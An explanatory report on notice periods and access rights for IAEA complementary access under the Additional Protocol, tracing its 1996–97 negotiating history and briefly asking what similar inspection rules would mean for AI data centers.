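# Notice periods for IAEA complementary access under the Additional Protocol, and what AI data-center access would need

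## What complementary access is and why it was created

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out checks, called safeguards, on whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. Most of these checks take place at reactors, fuel plants and stores that the state has declared. Complementary access, which is provided for in a supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol, lets inspectors enter places that ordinary inspections do not reach, such as a uranium mine, a workshop that makes centrifuge parts, or an office block next to a reactor. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but in some cases they give two hours or less. The IAEA's member states agreed on a model text for the protocol in 1997, six years after inspectors in Iraq uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that regular inspections had missed.

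### What a comprehensive safeguards agreement covers

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which puts all of the state's nuclear material under IAEA verification. A committee of member states negotiated the model text for these agreements in 1970 and 1971, and specialists call it by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

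The procedure resembles a financial audit. The state reports its whole stock of nuclear material, and inspectors verify that opening inventory. The state then keeps books and, under the rules collected in the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), must report changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. The operator also periodically counts and measures the material on site and compares the result with the books. Small gaps are normal at plants that handle material in bulk, because no measurement is exact. A statistically significant gap has to be explained, because it may mean loss, theft or diversion. The aim is to detect in good time the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which the possibility of a state making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out.

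This system has worked as an audit. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history from two US national laboratories, reports no significant diversion of nuclear material under an NPT agreement. But an audit starts from the client's own list. Inspectors can confirm that a state's declaration is correct, meaning that everything on it is where it should be, without learning whether it is complete. The IAEA has had a duty on paper to check both since the 1970s, although the working procedures in the second half of INFCIRC/153 gave it very few ways to check completeness.

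Rosenthal and colleagues describe several gaps in safeguards before the Additional Protocol. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to "strategic points" inside a declared facility, agreed with the state beforehand, and they ordinarily had no right to look into the building next door. Full accounting started only once uranium was pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so the IAEA saw little of mines and ore plants. States did not have to report trade in nuclear equipment, or research and manufacturing that involved no nuclear material, such as building and testing centrifuge rotors. A state also did not have to give the IAEA the design of a new facility until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so it could almost finish a secret plant without breaking its agreement.

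The weakness came partly from the IAEA's habits. The agency had the right to re-check the design of a working plant but seldom used it, and it did not systematically read open sources. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect there was a tacit assumption that national intelligence services would find any secret programme and tell the IAEA where it was.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Al Tuwaitha, where Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 gave the inspectors far wider powers than any safeguards agreement, and they searched the rest of the centre. In buildings no inspector had visited before, Iraq had separated plutonium, converted uranium into other chemical forms, and built and run electromagnetic enrichment equipment.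 Iraq also had larger plants elsewhere, some running and others under construction.

According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Iraq had used nearly every gap in the safeguards system. It properly declared the uranium concentrate it bought from Niger and Portugal, and did not use it in its secret programme. For that programme it produced more than 100 tons of its own at Al Qaim, which the ordinary reporting rules did not cover because the material was at too early a stage of processing. Iraq also had no firm duty to report its unfinished plants at Ash Sharqat and Al Furat, because they were still more than 180 days from receiving nuclear material. Iraq did violate its agreement by hiding nuclear material, but much of the apparatus around that material was outside the IAEA's view.

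At least one government already suspected one of the enrichment plants, at Al Tarmiya, before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip to the IAEA a year earlier would have led to an inspection. The IAEA could enter an undeclared site only through a special inspection, and requesting one took much stronger evidence than a suspicion.

### From special inspections to the Additional Protocol

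The IAEA soon tried to use that instrument in North Korea. The North Korean government declared in 1992 that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single campaign. Samples that inspectors wiped from the equipment suggested several campaigns, and American satellite images showed two structures nearby that looked like disguised stores of radioactive waste. North Korea called them military sites and refused entry. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, formally requested a special inspection, which North Korea also rejected. The agency's Board of Governors gave it three months to comply, but North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, which could not get the inspectors in either.

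The special inspection was slow and confrontational, so a lighter procedure with shorter notice would probably help with a state that wants to stay on good terms with the IAEA. But the length of the notice hardly matters if a government is prepared to refuse access.

South Africa, by contrast, let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary after it joined the NPT in 1991. Before it had admitted to any weapons programme, they were already investigating a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance, and an abandoned nuclear facility just outside the fence of the Pelindaba site. Rosenthal and colleagues write that the IAEA's questions about these places contributed to South Africa's decision to disclose in 1993 that it had built and then dismantled six weapons.

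The IAEA first closed the gaps it could under its existing agreements. In 1992 it changed the rules on when states must report the design of new facilities. In 1995 the Board accepted environmental sampling, the collection of dust and similar traces, wherever inspectors already had access. Inspectors needed new consent from states to go anywhere else. The IAEA's staff proposed a draft in June 1996, and a committee open to all member states worked on it from July 1996 to April 1997. The Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), in May 1997.

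The text of the Additional Protocol was a compromise between states that mainly wanted a stronger IAEA and states that mainly wanted to spare their nuclear industries cost and disruption. Rosenthal and colleagues think it would have failed if the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had not offered to accept some of the measures themselves. The United States accepted all the measures, while China and Russia accepted only those that concern their dealings with states without nuclear weapons.

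### How it differs from other visits

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. These activities fall into several legal categories, and the notice rules depend on the category.

| Visit | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | To check declared nuclear material against the books, normally at agreed points in a declared facility | Inspectors confirm that spent fuel is still in a reactor's cooling pond |
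| Ad hoc inspection | Typically, to check a state's opening report before routine inspections begin | In 1992 inspectors tested North Korea's first declaration at Yongbyon |
| Special inspection | To obtain information or access beyond the other inspections, when the IAEA considers what it has inadequate | The IAEA asked to see the two suspected waste stores in North Korea |
| Design information verification | To check that a facility is built and used as the state declared | Inspectors compare the layout of a new fuel plant with the drawings they received |
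| Complementary access | To visit a location under the Additional Protocol, whether or not it holds nuclear material | Inspectors enter a storage building on a reactor site that the state has listed as free of nuclear material |

Special inspections and complementary access are the easiest to confuse, since either can take inspectors to a place the state never declared, but they differ in political weight. Before it requested a special inspection in North Korea, the IAEA had carried out only one, in Romania, at the request of a government that wanted to clear up what its predecessor had done. The request to North Korea ended up at the Security Council. Complementary access is supposed to be unremarkable. At a site, the area that a state declares around a nuclear facility, inspectors can ask to see any building. Elsewhere, a question about the state's declarations or an inconsistency in them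 can be enough to justify a visit, without anyone accusing the state of wrongdoing.

Routine inspections check that declared material is still there, while inspectors also use complementary access to look for things that should not be there. In the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the director general singles out complementary access among the field activities for detecting undeclared steps towards a weapon. Iran applied the protocol for some years, until 2021, under its 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* records complementary access at three locations that Iran had not declared. In 2023, Iran and the IAEA were still discussing man-made uranium particles at one of them.

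### Who is bound

States can choose whether to conclude an Additional Protocol, because the NPT requires only a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Once a protocol is in force, the state is legally bound to grant access under its terms.

Most states have accepted the Additional Protocol. On 30 June 2025 the IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force, of which 138 also had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The other six were the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and India, whose safeguards agreements cover only selected facilities or items. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA Board in June 2026, welcomed Guinea and Somalia, which had brought both instruments into force that year. That makes 146 states with a protocol in force, 140 of which also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

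The states without an Additional Protocol in force matter more than their number suggests. Rosenthal and colleagues listed six NPT members without nuclear weapons that in 2009 had more than one nuclear facility and no protocol in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Only Mexico has since brought one into force. The other five are not on the IAEA's list for the end of 2023, and the states that have joined since then are Timor-Leste, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guinea and Somalia, none of which is suspected of enriching uranium in secret. Syria, Israel and Pakistan also have no protocol in force. Israel and Pakistan are outside the NPT and accept safeguards only on particular items. North Korea has not let inspectors in since 2009.

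Saudi Arabia, which has a young nuclear programme, has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but has not signed the Additional Protocol. A Reuters report of 18 November 2026, published by The Jerusalem Post as *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, describes a planned US-Saudi text that uses the protocol's notice periods but limits visits to declared sites. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the inspection terms "very satisfactory". In Iraq, such terms would probably have given inspectors access to the other buildings at Tuwaitha, a declared site, but they would not have covered Tarmiya, which was undeclared.

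The IAEA publishes a finding on each state every year, and joining the Additional Protocol gives a state the chance of a better one. For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the finding covers only declared nuclear material, because the IAEA does not think it can give credible assurance about undeclared material. For a state that also has a protocol in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state, declared or not, remained in peaceful activities. Before drawing it, IAEA staff check everything they know about the state for inconsistencies, including its own declarations, the results of field visits, open sources and information from third parties. States that receive this conclusion can then move to a lighter inspection schedule, which the IAEA applied in 70 states in 2023.

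States do not automatically receive the broader conclusion when they join. For 2024 the IAEA drew it for 75 of the 137 states with both instruments, including Morocco for the first time. According to the European Union, the number for 2025 was again 75, and evaluations continued for 63 other states. Ukraine has a protocol but did not receive the broader conclusion, because conditions outside its control keep inspectors from verifying some of its declared material.

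The IAEA bases the broader conclusion on finding no sign of hidden work, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the agency's chance of noticing such a sign. Knowing which states have joined the protocol is not enough to judge that chance, which depends largely on how much notice a state is due, how much warning it actually gets, how often inspectors use their right of access, and whether two hours or a day is enough time to clear out a room. The same questions would arise if states agreed on limits for artificial intelligence and wanted to check them inside AI data centers, the buildings full of specialised computers where companies train and run their models. It is unclear how much of a system designed for uranium, which leaves dust behind, would work for computation.

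## The 24-hour and two-hour rules

The notice rules take up two short paragraphs of Article 4 of the Model Additional Protocol. The full text is in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of treaty documents. Article 4.b sets the periods:

- Normally, the IAEA must give the state at least 24 hours' notice.
- If inspectors are visiting a site anyway, for a design information verification or an ad hoc or routine inspection, the IAEA can ask to see any other place on that site with at least two hours' notice.
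- In exceptional circumstances, the notice for a place on that site can be less than two hours.

Under Article 4.c, the notice must be in writing and must give the reasons for the visit and the activities the inspectors plan. For example, the IAEA might write that inspectors want to check a warehouse for undeclared nuclear material and will look around, measure radiation and wipe some surfaces to collect dust.

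The two-hour notice period depends on the place and on whether inspectors are already there on other business. The IAEA can give two hours' notice to see a storage building next to a reactor while inspectors are there to inspect the reactor, but it must give the state 24 hours to see the same building in a month when it has no other business on the site. The history by Rosenthal and colleagues, which is the main source on how states negotiated the notice periods, states this condition correctly in its text, but its table omits it and gives two hours for "sites" in general.

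The notice periods are the same nearly everywhere. When the IAEA's Board approved the model, it wanted every protocol with a comprehensive safeguards state to contain all of the model's measures, so such a state cannot negotiate a longer period, such as three days. The exceptions are among the six states that have a protocol but no comprehensive agreement. According to *Additional Protocol*, a fact sheet from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Russian and Chinese protocols give inspectors no right of physical access and India's has no provisions for complementary access, so the notice periods have no effect in those three countries.

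### A minimum for the state, with no deadline for entry

Article 4.b requires the IAEA to give the state at least 24 hours' notice, so it does not entitle inspectors to enter within 24 hours. The state can turn away an inspector who arrives 20 hours after notice, and the IAEA can choose to give three days' notice. The Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises the US Congress, likewise describes a duty on the agency to notify the government at least 24 hours before it inspects a location.

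Article 4 sets no latest time for entry. The state's duty to be ready comes mainly from Article 5, which requires it to provide access. The IAEA states in its guidance that it expects states to grant this access without delay. If the IAEA gives proper notice for 10 a.m. on Thursday and the state grants access at 4 p.m., the state has probably failed in its duty, but it has not missed a deadline in the protocol.

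Switzerland has written a deadline into its own law. Its *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* requires an operator to let inspectors into a facility within two hours when they make an unannounced inspection. The two hours run from the notice in the French text, but from the inspectors' arrival in the English translation. Counting from arrival could give an operator an extra hour or more, depending on how far away the inspectors are when they give notice.

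Under Article 4.e, access takes place only during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. The model text does not define regular working hours, which leaves some room for argument at a plant that runs day and night. Nothing in the article pauses the notice period overnight or at weekends, but inspectors may have to wait for the next working day after it ends. If the IAEA gives 24 hours' notice at noon on a Friday, in a country where people work Monday to Friday and start at 8 a.m., the inspectors cannot insist on entry until 8 a.m. on Monday, 68 hours after the notice was given.

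Article 4.f lets the state send representatives with the inspectors, provided that this does not delay or impede them, a condition that already applied to ordinary inspections. A government that cannot find an escort within two hours is therefore not entitled to more time. But inspectors still need somebody to unlock the door and keep them away from radiation hazards, so a badly organised state could unintentionally delay them.

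### How the periods compare with those for inspections

States that joined the Additional Protocol already had notice rules for inspections in their comprehensive safeguards agreements. The first seven rows below come from INFCIRC/153, the model for those agreements, and the last three from the Additional Protocol.

| Visit | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Design information verification | One week |
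| Ad hoc inspection to check the state's opening report, or changes since then | One week |
| Ad hoc inspection of nuclear material entering or leaving the country | 24 hours |
| Routine inspection of a sealed store or a plant other than a reactor, with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 24 hours |
| Other routine inspections | One week |
| A portion of routine inspections, chosen by random sampling | None |
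| Special inspection | No fixed period: as promptly as possible after the IAEA and the state have consulted |
| Complementary access to a place on a site, in conjunction with another visit there | Two hours, if the IAEA asks for it |
| The same, in exceptional circumstances | Less than two hours |
| All other complementary access | 24 hours |

The IAEA must announce a routine inspection of a power reactor a week ahead, and the announcement must give the inspectors' names, the facility and the period of the visit. So when inspectors use the two-hour rule at a reactor, the operator has usually known for a week that they were coming, but learns which building they want to see only two hours ahead. At a plant that handles plutonium, the operator may have known about the inspection for only a day.

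Unannounced inspections are the exception, and even they come with some warning. The IAEA must periodically tell the state the general periods in which it expects to inspect, whether the inspections are announced or not. Under the model for the IAEA's detailed arrangements with a state, it does this twice a year if the state has supplied enough information about its plants' operating plans. According to the American delegation in the protocol negotiations, the IAEA had also come to give two hours' notice before inspections that were officially unannounced. The IAEA acknowledges that states may find it hard to arrange escorts for these inspections but insists on its right to carry them out.

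### The negotiations of 1996 and 1997

The IAEA's staff, the Secretariat, first proposed stricter rules than states eventually accepted. Under its draft, inspectors already on a site for another visit could ask to see any place there without notice. For everything else, the IAEA would give at least 24 hours' notice before inspectors arrived. The limit to working hours also came from this draft rather than from later demands by reluctant states.

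Most of the argument was about access without notice. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a practical problem behind many of the objections. The side buildings on a nuclear site often hold no nuclear material, and the officials who take inspectors around the reactor may not be able to get into them. At the first meetings, in July 1996, Japan asked for 24 hours' notice in principle. Later in the meetings, the Secretariat said it would be unreasonable to make an inspector who asks what is behind a control room door wait until the next day. But it said a state might reasonably ask for some notice if the inspector wants to see an adjacent building that people do not use every day and cannot open immediately. Belgium later said that at least 24 hours was absolutely essential in every case, to avoid confusion.

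After these meetings, Japan, Belgium, Egypt and Germany proposed in writing that 24 hours' notice should apply everywhere. Argentina pointed out that a government might need even longer to get into private property. By October, Algeria had proposed a minimum of 36 hours for all locations, and Egypt and Syria had proposed at least 48. In the new year, Brazil was still worried that 24 hours was too short, and Chile had the same concern about places that the government did not directly control. Syria and Saudi Arabia then asked for 48 or even 72 hours, because countries have different procedures for admitting inspectors and their equipment.

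One of the better reasons was that a government may well need a court's permission to enter a private workshop and cannot always get it in a day. The argument about entry procedures was weaker, since another article of the protocol requires states to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, although these do not cover customs clearance for their equipment. The longer periods would also have been inconsistent with these states' existing safeguards agreements. With 48 hours' notice for every complementary access, a state would have had more warning of a visit to an empty building than of a routine inspection at a plutonium store. Rosenthal and colleagues note that some of the states that objected to short notice were in effect rejecting the unannounced inspections in their own safeguards agreements.

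New Zealand, the United States, Finland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria opposed a 24-hour rule for places on a site that inspectors were already visiting. The Netherlands agreed but wanted a short notice period, during which inspectors could stay on the premises. The Secretariat then explained that by "no notice" it had meant short notice, since some notice was clearly necessary. It added that a maximum of two hours had worked in field trials of the new measures.

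Germany had earlier asked for 24 hours' notice everywhere, but in January 1997 it proposed the compromise. Notice would generally be 24 hours, but the IAEA could ask to shorten it to "two hours or even less" for places on a site where inspectors were carrying out another visit. Fourteen other states supported this, several of them with changes. Australia wanted at least two hours' notice because some states might have problems with less. The Netherlands worried that even two hours might not be enough to find an escort. The United Kingdom wanted to prevent states from using the written reasons to delay the visit. The United States argued that two hours' notice was nothing new, given how the IAEA handled unannounced inspections. Algeria and Saudi Arabia still preferred 24 hours.

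During these months, the two-hour limit changed from a maximum to a minimum. After the October meetings, the committee's chairman circulated a draft with several options in brackets. One was short notice "not exceeding two hours". Another would have obliged the state to grant access within two hours if the IAEA thought that a full day's notice would defeat the purpose of the visit. Either option would have limited how long a state could keep inspectors waiting. The final text instead protects the state by requiring notice of "at least two hours". A summary such as "access within two hours" therefore describes an option that the delegates dropped.

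The Secretariat's best evidence for short notice came from the field trials. In 34 of 35 cases, inspectors who had arrived at a location got into other places on the site within 15 minutes. Rosenthal and colleagues later describe this as 15 minutes' notice having worked consistently, but the figure measures how quickly inspectors got in, not how much notice they gave. No delegation questioned the figure. It suggests that two hours is generous if the only problem is finding a key and an escort. But 35 cases is a small number, and a government that takes part in a trial has good reason to make it go smoothly, so the result doesn't show how a government would behave if it had something to hide in the building.

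The calls for 48 and 72 hours' notice came up again when the committee discussed the chairman's next draft. He refused to reopen the question because INFCIRC/153 already had a 24-hour rule for the most sensitive plants. In February 1997 he produced essentially the wording that is now in Article 4, and neither the committee nor the Board commented on it further.

### What counts as exceptional

The chairman's draft of January 1997 would have let the IAEA enter without advance notice in "exceptional circumstances". Japan accepted the phrase on the understanding that it meant something like a "hot pursuit", or a clear and present danger like the one in Iraq. South Korea wanted the phrase interpreted very strictly. Japan also suggested the milder wording that the committee adopted, that notice "may be less than two hours".

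The Secretariat did not think that anyone could write a complete list of exceptional circumstances. It could accept Japan's understanding, although it found "hot pursuit" too dramatic, and it wanted the phrase to also cover the much more ordinary case of an inspector on a site who sees something puzzling and asks for an explanation and a look inside. The IAEA might use the clause once in a decade under Japan's reading, but could use it on almost any visit under the Secretariat's.

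The committee never settled the difference, and the protocol doesn't define "exceptional circumstances". Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the text and the record that the IAEA alone decides when circumstances are exceptional. On paper, this gives the IAEA considerable power, because a state that disagrees has no right to delay the visit while it argues. The text also sets no minimum notice in such cases. Inspectors presumably still have to put their request in writing, since Article 4.c applies to every case, but a handwritten note at the door might be enough.

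### A locked building and a distant workshop

Two hypothetical cases show how the rules work over a day. In the first, inspectors are at a power reactor for a routine inspection that the IAEA announced a week earlier. The site also has a locked building that the state has declared as storage for spare pumps.

- 09:00: Two inspectors start checking the spent fuel. An official from the national nuclear authority is with them.
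- 10:00: The inspectors hand the official a written request to see the pump store. They give their reason, which is to make sure that it holds no undeclared nuclear material, and they list what they want to do inside. The two hours begin.
- 10:15: In nearly all of the field-trial cases, inspectors would have been inside by now. Here a contractor has the key and is not on the site.
- 10:15 to 12:00: The operator sends for the key and checks that the building is safe to enter. The authority looks for a second official, so that one of them can stay at the fuel pond. The inspectors carry on with their work there.
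- 12:00: The inspectors can insist on going in, whether or not the second official has arrived.

Article 4 has no rule about who may watch the pump store during the two-hour notice period, from ten to twelve. An inspector could perhaps stand outside, but the article gives the IAEA no right to seal the door during that time.

The time of day also affects how much notice the state gets. If inspectors request access at 15:30 and the working day ends at 17:00, the two hours end after working hours. The state can then make them wait until 08:00 the next day, sixteen and a half hours after the request. Inspectors who want to give only two hours' notice have to ask before mid-afternoon.

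The second case is a workshop that makes centrifuge rotor tubes in another city. The state has declared it, but it is not part of any nuclear site. The IAEA has a question about the workshop's output, and the state's answer has not resolved it.

- Wednesday, 10:00: The IAEA sends its written notice to the national authority. It does not have to contact the owner of the workshop.
- 11:00: The authority passes the notice on to the owner. In the United States, under the *Code of Federal Regulations*, this is the job of the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department.
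- 13:00 to 17:00: The owner and the officials work out which drawings and machines they need to protect as commercial or security secrets. Under the American rules, a government advance team can come to help with the preparations if one has been requested and is available.
- 17:00: The workshop closes for the night, while the notice period continues.
- Thursday, 08:00: The workshop opens again. The inspectors may be in a hotel around the corner, but only 22 hours have passed and they cannot yet insist on entry.
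- 10:00: The inspectors can insist on going in.

The workshop's owner has been alone in the building for fifteen hours overnight. If the IAEA had sent the notice at 10:00 on a Friday, inspectors could not have entered until 08:00 on Monday, 70 hours later. Inspectors already in the country for a reactor inspection would have had to wait just as long, because the workshop is not on the reactor's site.

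### When an unannounced inspection leads somewhere else

Suppose inspectors arrive unannounced at an enrichment plant and find paperwork for a delivery of equipment that is not there. They want to see where it went.

If the equipment may be in another building on the same site, the two-hour rule probably applies. Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the text or the record about complementary access that arises from an unannounced inspection, but they think it reasonable to assume the two-hour rule would apply. That seems right, at least within the same site, because INFCIRC/153 treats unannounced inspections as a portion of routine inspections, and the two-hour rule covers routine inspections without distinguishing between announced and unannounced ones.

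An inspection without notice probably does not entitle the IAEA to complementary access without notice. Under Article 1 of the protocol, the older safeguards agreement applies only where it is compatible with the protocol, and Article 4.b sets its own minimum. Inspectors can therefore go straight to the agreed points inside an enrichment plant but must give two hours' notice to enter a shed next to it. If they saw people loading crates from the shed onto a lorry, the IAEA could call the circumstances exceptional and go in sooner.

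If the equipment is in a warehouse across town, the IAEA must give the state 24 hours' notice, however little notice it gave for the inspection that produced the lead. The clause on exceptional circumstances applies only to places on a site, so Japan's "hot pursuit" ends at the site boundary. Even if inspectors saw a lorry take the equipment out of the gate, they would have to give a full day's notice to visit wherever it stopped. The notice would also have to include the reasons for the visit, so the state would learn roughly what the inspectors had found while the equipment was still in the warehouse.

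The IAEA can get in faster in two ways, and both depend on the state. Article 8 of the protocol lets a state offer more access than it has to, and a government with an innocent explanation would have good reason to open the warehouse the same afternoon. The IAEA could also ask for a special inspection, which has no minimum notice period. But it must first consult the state, and it needs the state's agreement to go beyond the usual locations. If the state objects, the IAEA has to return to the slow procedure that failed in North Korea.

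The notice period can therefore depend on where the site ends. The state draws this boundary in the information it gives the IAEA about each facility. Its choice is limited, because the protocol's definition of a site also includes certain installations that stand alongside the facility and serve it, such as waste stores and hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material). Some cases will still be doubtful. For a building like the abandoned one just outside the fence at Pelindaba, in South Africa, inspectors might have to give two hours' notice or 24 hours', depending on where the government had drawn the boundary.

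## Where inspectors may go, on what grounds, and what they may do

The site boundary affects the grounds inspectors need for access as well as the length of the notice. They can ask to see any building inside the boundary without suspecting anything in particular, but outside it they often need a specific question that the state has not answered. Article 5 of the Model Additional Protocol lists the places inspectors may go, Article 4.a gives the grounds for visiting them, and Article 6 lists what inspectors may do there. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) contains all three articles.

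### Five classes of location

| Place | Permitted ground | Minimum notice | What inspectors may do | Can the state offer other means instead of entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a site | Selective access, to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities | 24 hours; two hours or less during another visit to the site | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals | No |
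| Declared mines and ore plants, and declared places with source material, exempted material or certain waste | The same | 24 hours | Look around, count and measure nuclear material, take samples, use radiation detectors, check records of the material | No |
| Decommissioned facilities and similar places | To confirm that the place is decommissioned, as the state declared | 24 hours; the shorter periods can apply on a site | The same as on a site | No |
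| Declared research, manufacturing and import locations outside a site | To resolve a question or inconsistency | 24 hours | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, check production and shipping records | Yes, if it is unable to give access |
| Any other location the IAEA specifies | To resolve a question or inconsistency | 24 hours | Take environmental samples; look around and use radiation detectors only if the results leave the question open | Yes, if it is unable to give access, including at adjacent locations |

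In the first four classes, inspectors can also use other objective methods that have proved technically feasible, once the Board has agreed to them and the IAEA has consulted the state. In the last class, they can use further methods only if the state agrees.

The site rules apply to everything inside the boundary, from the reactor hall to the canteen. They also apply to a centrifuge laboratory on a site, which would belong to the fourth class if it were in a business park.

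The second class includes places that few people would think of as nuclear. States must declare each location with more than ten tonnes of uranium, or twenty of thorium, that is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. They must also declare some material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards. The IAEA's guidance lists a company with several hundred tonnes of uranium oxide for making ceramics, a university with 35 grams of enriched uranium for experiments, and a manufacturer with 21.5 tonnes of depleted uranium for radiation shielding as examples. Once the oxide is made into finished ceramics, the state no longer has to report it.

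The list of permitted activities is longest for this second class, because these places have material to count and records to compare it with. Article 6 doesn't mention records for sites, but inspectors who are there for a routine inspection can examine the facility's accounts. Article 6 mentions seals only for sites and decommissioned places, so inspectors who find a puzzling crate in a workshop outside a site have no express right to seal it overnight.

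The fourth class contains places that may never have held nuclear material, such as a government-funded laboratory that tests enrichment equipment or a factory that makes centrifuge parts. For private research, the state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to report work on enrichment, reprocessing and certain kinds of waste. It does not have to report private research on reactor design, so a company's reactor-design office would normally belong to the last class.

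### The ban on "mechanistic or systematic" checks

Article 4.a begins by forbidding the IAEA to "mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what states declare under the protocol. Many delegations felt that the agency sometimes checked declared nuclear material without asking whether the check was worth the effort. They didn't want it to check thousands of workshops and laboratories the same way.

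Neither the protocol nor the negotiating record defines "mechanistically" or "systematically", and some delegations did not understand how the two words differed. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that the IAEA should not verify these declarations the way it verifies nuclear material accounts, where it tries to reach a statistically sound conclusion on every balance. Visiting every declared mine each year would probably break the rule, but returning to one mine because its production figures look odd would not. If the IAEA abused its right of access, the Board could cut the safeguards budget or give the director general direct orders.

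In the first two classes, access is "selective", and the IAEA can ask to see a building without having any doubt about it. The committee did not discuss who would make the selection, and Rosenthal and colleagues assume that the Secretariat will. Germany proposed random sampling as one method. The United States objected that this contradicted the idea of selective access, and the committee dropped the proposal. The IAEA is therefore not supposed to use random sampling for complementary access, though it can for unannounced routine inspections. That may have been a mistake, since random sampling would keep a government from using what it knows about the IAEA's interests to guess which buildings inspectors will choose.

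The Secretariat indicated that inspectors would ask for access if they saw something they did not understand. It also indicated that, to save money, they would normally visit places on a site only together with routine inspections.

In the last two classes, the IAEA may request access only if it has a question about whether the state's declarations are correct and complete, or has found an inconsistency in them. Japan, Brazil and Egypt, among others, wanted this condition to apply to complementary access in general. The United States replied that the IAEA needed largely unrestricted access at nuclear sites to make sure that nobody was using the buildings for covert work, as Iraq had at Tuwaitha. The compromise applied the condition only to places where the state had not declared nuclear material. Governments already regulated most places with nuclear material, while places without it were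 generally in private hands.

Even a minor question or inconsistency can justify an IAEA visit. Brazil wanted to require a "significant" inconsistency, but the committee refused because a state could then have delayed a visit by disputing whether an inconsistency was significant. South Korea wanted to allow sampling at the less nuclear locations only when the question arose from the state's own information or earlier visits. The Secretariat objected that this would exclude open sources, and no other state supported the idea. A newspaper article or a tip from another government can therefore be enough. This would have helped with Al Tarmiya, the Iraqi enrichment plant that at least one government suspected before the 1991 war.

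The state usually learns of the question before it receives notice of a visit, because Article 4.d requires the IAEA to give it a chance to clear it up first. The IAEA may request access without waiting if it considers that the delay would undermine the purpose of the access, but it still cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had an opportunity to explain.

### Offering something other than entry

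The option of "other means" arose from an argument about private property. The protocol lets inspectors ask to enter places that the government may have no right to enter. The Secretariat's early drafts therefore allowed states to take account of constitutional rules on property and searches, mainly at places without nuclear material. In January 1997 Germany asked for this allowance to apply at every location, with support from Belgium, Chile, Algeria and Saudi Arabia.

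Australia had already argued against such clauses, saying that treaties prevail over domestic law and that a state could not sign one and then avoid its duties by citing domestic circumstances. Spain accepted that international law prevailed but still found it unacceptable for the protocol to conflict with constitutional rules on private property. It suggested a strict rule for installations under state control and a "best efforts" rule for everything else.

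The final text is fairly close to Spain's suggestion, but it distinguishes places by whether the state has declared nuclear material there, and its access articles do not mention constitutions. For the first three classes, the state must provide access. For the last two, a state that is "unable" to provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA's requirements by other means, without delay.

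The committee's chairman called this a serious obligation, and the United States said the phrase carried considerable weight in legal language. Mexico had objected to the same phrase in the article on private research, saying it was imprecise and might create loopholes. Both views seem reasonable. "Unable" is stricter than "unwilling", and the state has to meet the IAEA's requirements rather than its own idea of them. But the protocol does not specify who decides whether a state is unable, or how good the substitute must be. A government might offer documents, photographs or a visit to the plot next door. The American rules expressly allow the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to offer adjacent locations or other means where the government cannot provide access to a location.

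### Places the state never declared

The second and fourth classes cover only places that the state has identified in its declarations. If the state leaves a uranium mine out, the mine falls into the last class. The omission breaks the protocol, but it also reduces what inspectors may do at the mine.

A state with an Additional Protocol would have to declare a plant like Al Qaim, where Iraq produced uranium for its secret programme. Inspectors could then ask to see it without any particular suspicion, measure the uranium and compare it with the records. If the state had not declared the plant, the IAEA would first need a question or inconsistency to resolve, and could then ask for access only to carry out "location-specific environmental sampling", which means collecting air, water, soil, vegetation or dust at the location and in its immediate vicinity.

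Under Article 6.d, inspectors may use visual observation and radiation detectors only if the sampling results do not resolve the question. They need the state's agreement to do anything else, such as read the shipping records. Inspectors taking samples will see the room they are in, but the state could argue that they have no right yet to walk through the rest of the building, and the text would support that argument.

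Starting with samples makes sense for nuclear material because uranium particles can remain in a building long after the work has stopped, as inspectors found in Iran. The state can also check the result. When Algeria asked for three samples each time, one for the IAEA, one for the state and one as a control, the Secretariat replied that this was already the procedure.

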